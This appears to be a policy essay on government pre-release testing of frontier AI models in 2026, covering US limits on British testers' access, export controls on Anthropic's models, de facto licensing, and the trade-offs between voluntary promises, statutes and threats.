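On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

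Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the British until American officials had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an official explained the request by saying "Because they’re American companies" and called it the policy for every new frontier model. The policy had not always excluded the British, who had helped to test Fable 5 in the spring and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

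The request had some logic, because a model that finds flaws in software may find them in American government systems, and officials wanted to repair those first. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and a second team of testers might have found flaws that the first one missed. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that the White House had reversed its position by 11 October. In December the institute published its examination of an unreleased version of Mythos 5.2, which suggests that access did resume.

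A government's legal right to examine an AI model is less useful when the developer must first obey another government. Despite the European Commission's legal powers, American export controls delayed its testing of Mythos for months, The New Indian Express reported. The formal controls lasted less than three weeks, but Anthropic had agreed to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations even after they ended. For part of the delay, the Commission could not yet have compelled any developer to cooperate. Even so, the British had evaluated the first Mythos in April under a voluntary agreement.

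### Is this still voluntary?

Several writers now describe the American arrangement as licensing without a statute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the most detailed case. It argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does: the government sets a secret standard, helps decide who gets a model early, and has shown it will take a model off the market. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the *Lawfare* one, so they shouldn't count as two independent opinions. But Transformer, whose writers think some form of licensing may well be necessary, reached the same conclusion on the weekend of the withdrawal. It called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted after release and without an agreed threshold.

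In the administration's favour, no law obliged OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the company could have launched as planned. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had, but OpenAI had just seen the administration cause its closest competitor to lose its best product on a Friday evening. For a developer that depends on selling its newest model, a request made so soon after that works much like a law.

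"Licensing" may be too generous a term, because a licensing system usually has written criteria and some way to appeal. A company that wants to build a reactor also knows what it has to submit and who will decide. The Atlantic Council notes that the Commerce Department often explains its export restrictions in the Federal Register but settled Anthropic's terms in private, which leaves the next company without guidance. The Council also considers export controls the wrong tool, because they normally restrict particular uses, such as building a weapon, rather than cut off a commercial service for a whole class of people.

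### The security case for early access

Supporters of early access have a good argument, which the dispute over the June controls tends to hide. A model that can find thousands of flaws is useful to whoever gets it first, and defenders who have it a month before attackers can fix many of those flaws. The Congressional Research Service thinks early review may help detect such dangers. Even the harshest critics of the June controls mostly accept this. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

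The critics and defenders disagree more about what officials may do after seeing models early than about whether they should see them early. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wants to go no further than the voluntary tests. It endorses a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share models with new abilities a few weeks before release, so that officials can find threats and respond through existing channels. This would have been enough for most of the models CAISI has tested. But it would not help if a developer saw a bad result and launched anyway, which is when a power to delay matters. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress think Congress should grant such a power, with limits. The Center would make it temporary and add compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

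### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The James Madison Institute's deeper worry is that whoever controls a "choke point" will use it to exert political power. The standard example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the company wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and broad domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon argued that a private company's rules should not constrain military policy.

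In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. A federal judge called the move "Orwellian". Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products over six months, and the two sides went to court. Throughout the dispute, the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic.

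No direct evidence shows that the quarrel caused the June controls, and some evidence suggests it did not. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, while the litigation with the Pentagon continued. The government also held back GPT-5.6, whose developer had signed a contract with the Pentagon. If officials had only wanted to punish Anthropic, they would have had no reason to slow down its main rival.

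On the other hand, the administration had already removed a CAISI director, reportedly over his Anthropic connections, so politics had already affected the testing office. The June letter gave no details that an outsider could check. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excludes its Democratic counterpart. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the public couldn't tell from the published rules if it had. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, suggested within days that the ban might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

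A developer may become more guarded even without proof of retaliation. If its lawyers think there is a one-in-ten chance that a candid answer will be used against it in an unrelated dispute, they will advise shorter answers. The administration could reduce that suspicion with little effort by publishing its procedures and its reasons for each restriction, even if it kept the technical details secret.

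### Promise, law and threat

Since 2023, governments have tried all three ways of getting cooperation, sometimes with the same company in the same month.

| Arrangement | Basis | Most that governments obtained | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Promise | Pledges to test models and share information | Any company, for itself |
| Executive Order 14110 | Law, through a presidential order | Reports on training, security and test results | The next president |
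| CAISI agreements | Promise | Unreleased models, often with weakened safeguards | Either side |
| British agreements | Promise | Unreleased models | Either side, and for a time the White House |
| EU AI Act | Statute | Testing of Mythos, months late | EU legislators |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Threat backed by export law | Withdrawal, a new filter and wider access | The Commerce Department |
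| GPT-5.6 preview | Request, soon after a threat | A delay of about two weeks | OpenAI, at its own risk |

Companies' promises gave officials access to unreleased models, which the Biden order never did, and those promises survived a change of president. But companies promised most readily what also helped them. A firm benefits from free expert testing of its safeguards but not from a delayed launch, and no frontier developer is known to have signed an agreement that lets government testers postpone a launch.

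There is little evidence on how well legal duties work, because few have been in force for long. The Biden order mainly shows that a new president can revoke a duty created by executive order. Europe's rules are statutory, but the outcome of the Commission's first requests isn't known. It is too early to conclude that legal duties don't work, since companies also took years, and needed a real prospect of penalties, to submit overdue notices under the duty to report on chemicals.

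Threats got results fastest. In under three weeks the Commerce Department obtained commitments that went well beyond the 2024 memorandum, and OpenAI accepted a delay that no earlier commitment had covered. But the disruption was widespread, and the danger that prompted it appears to have been small. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were using the suspended model.

The Fable episode also does less visible harm by discouraging candour. It gives developers the same reason to avoid bad news as the firm in the earlier worked example, since a report of one narrow weakness was enough to take a product off the market, even though Anthropic had let government testers attack it before launch. A company in that position has reason to keep minor findings private and to ask its partners to do the same. Anthropic has so far done the opposite by opening a programme that invites outside researchers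 to report ways past Fable's safeguards. It can sustain this openness only if officials respond to the next such report by asking for a repair before they order a shutdown.
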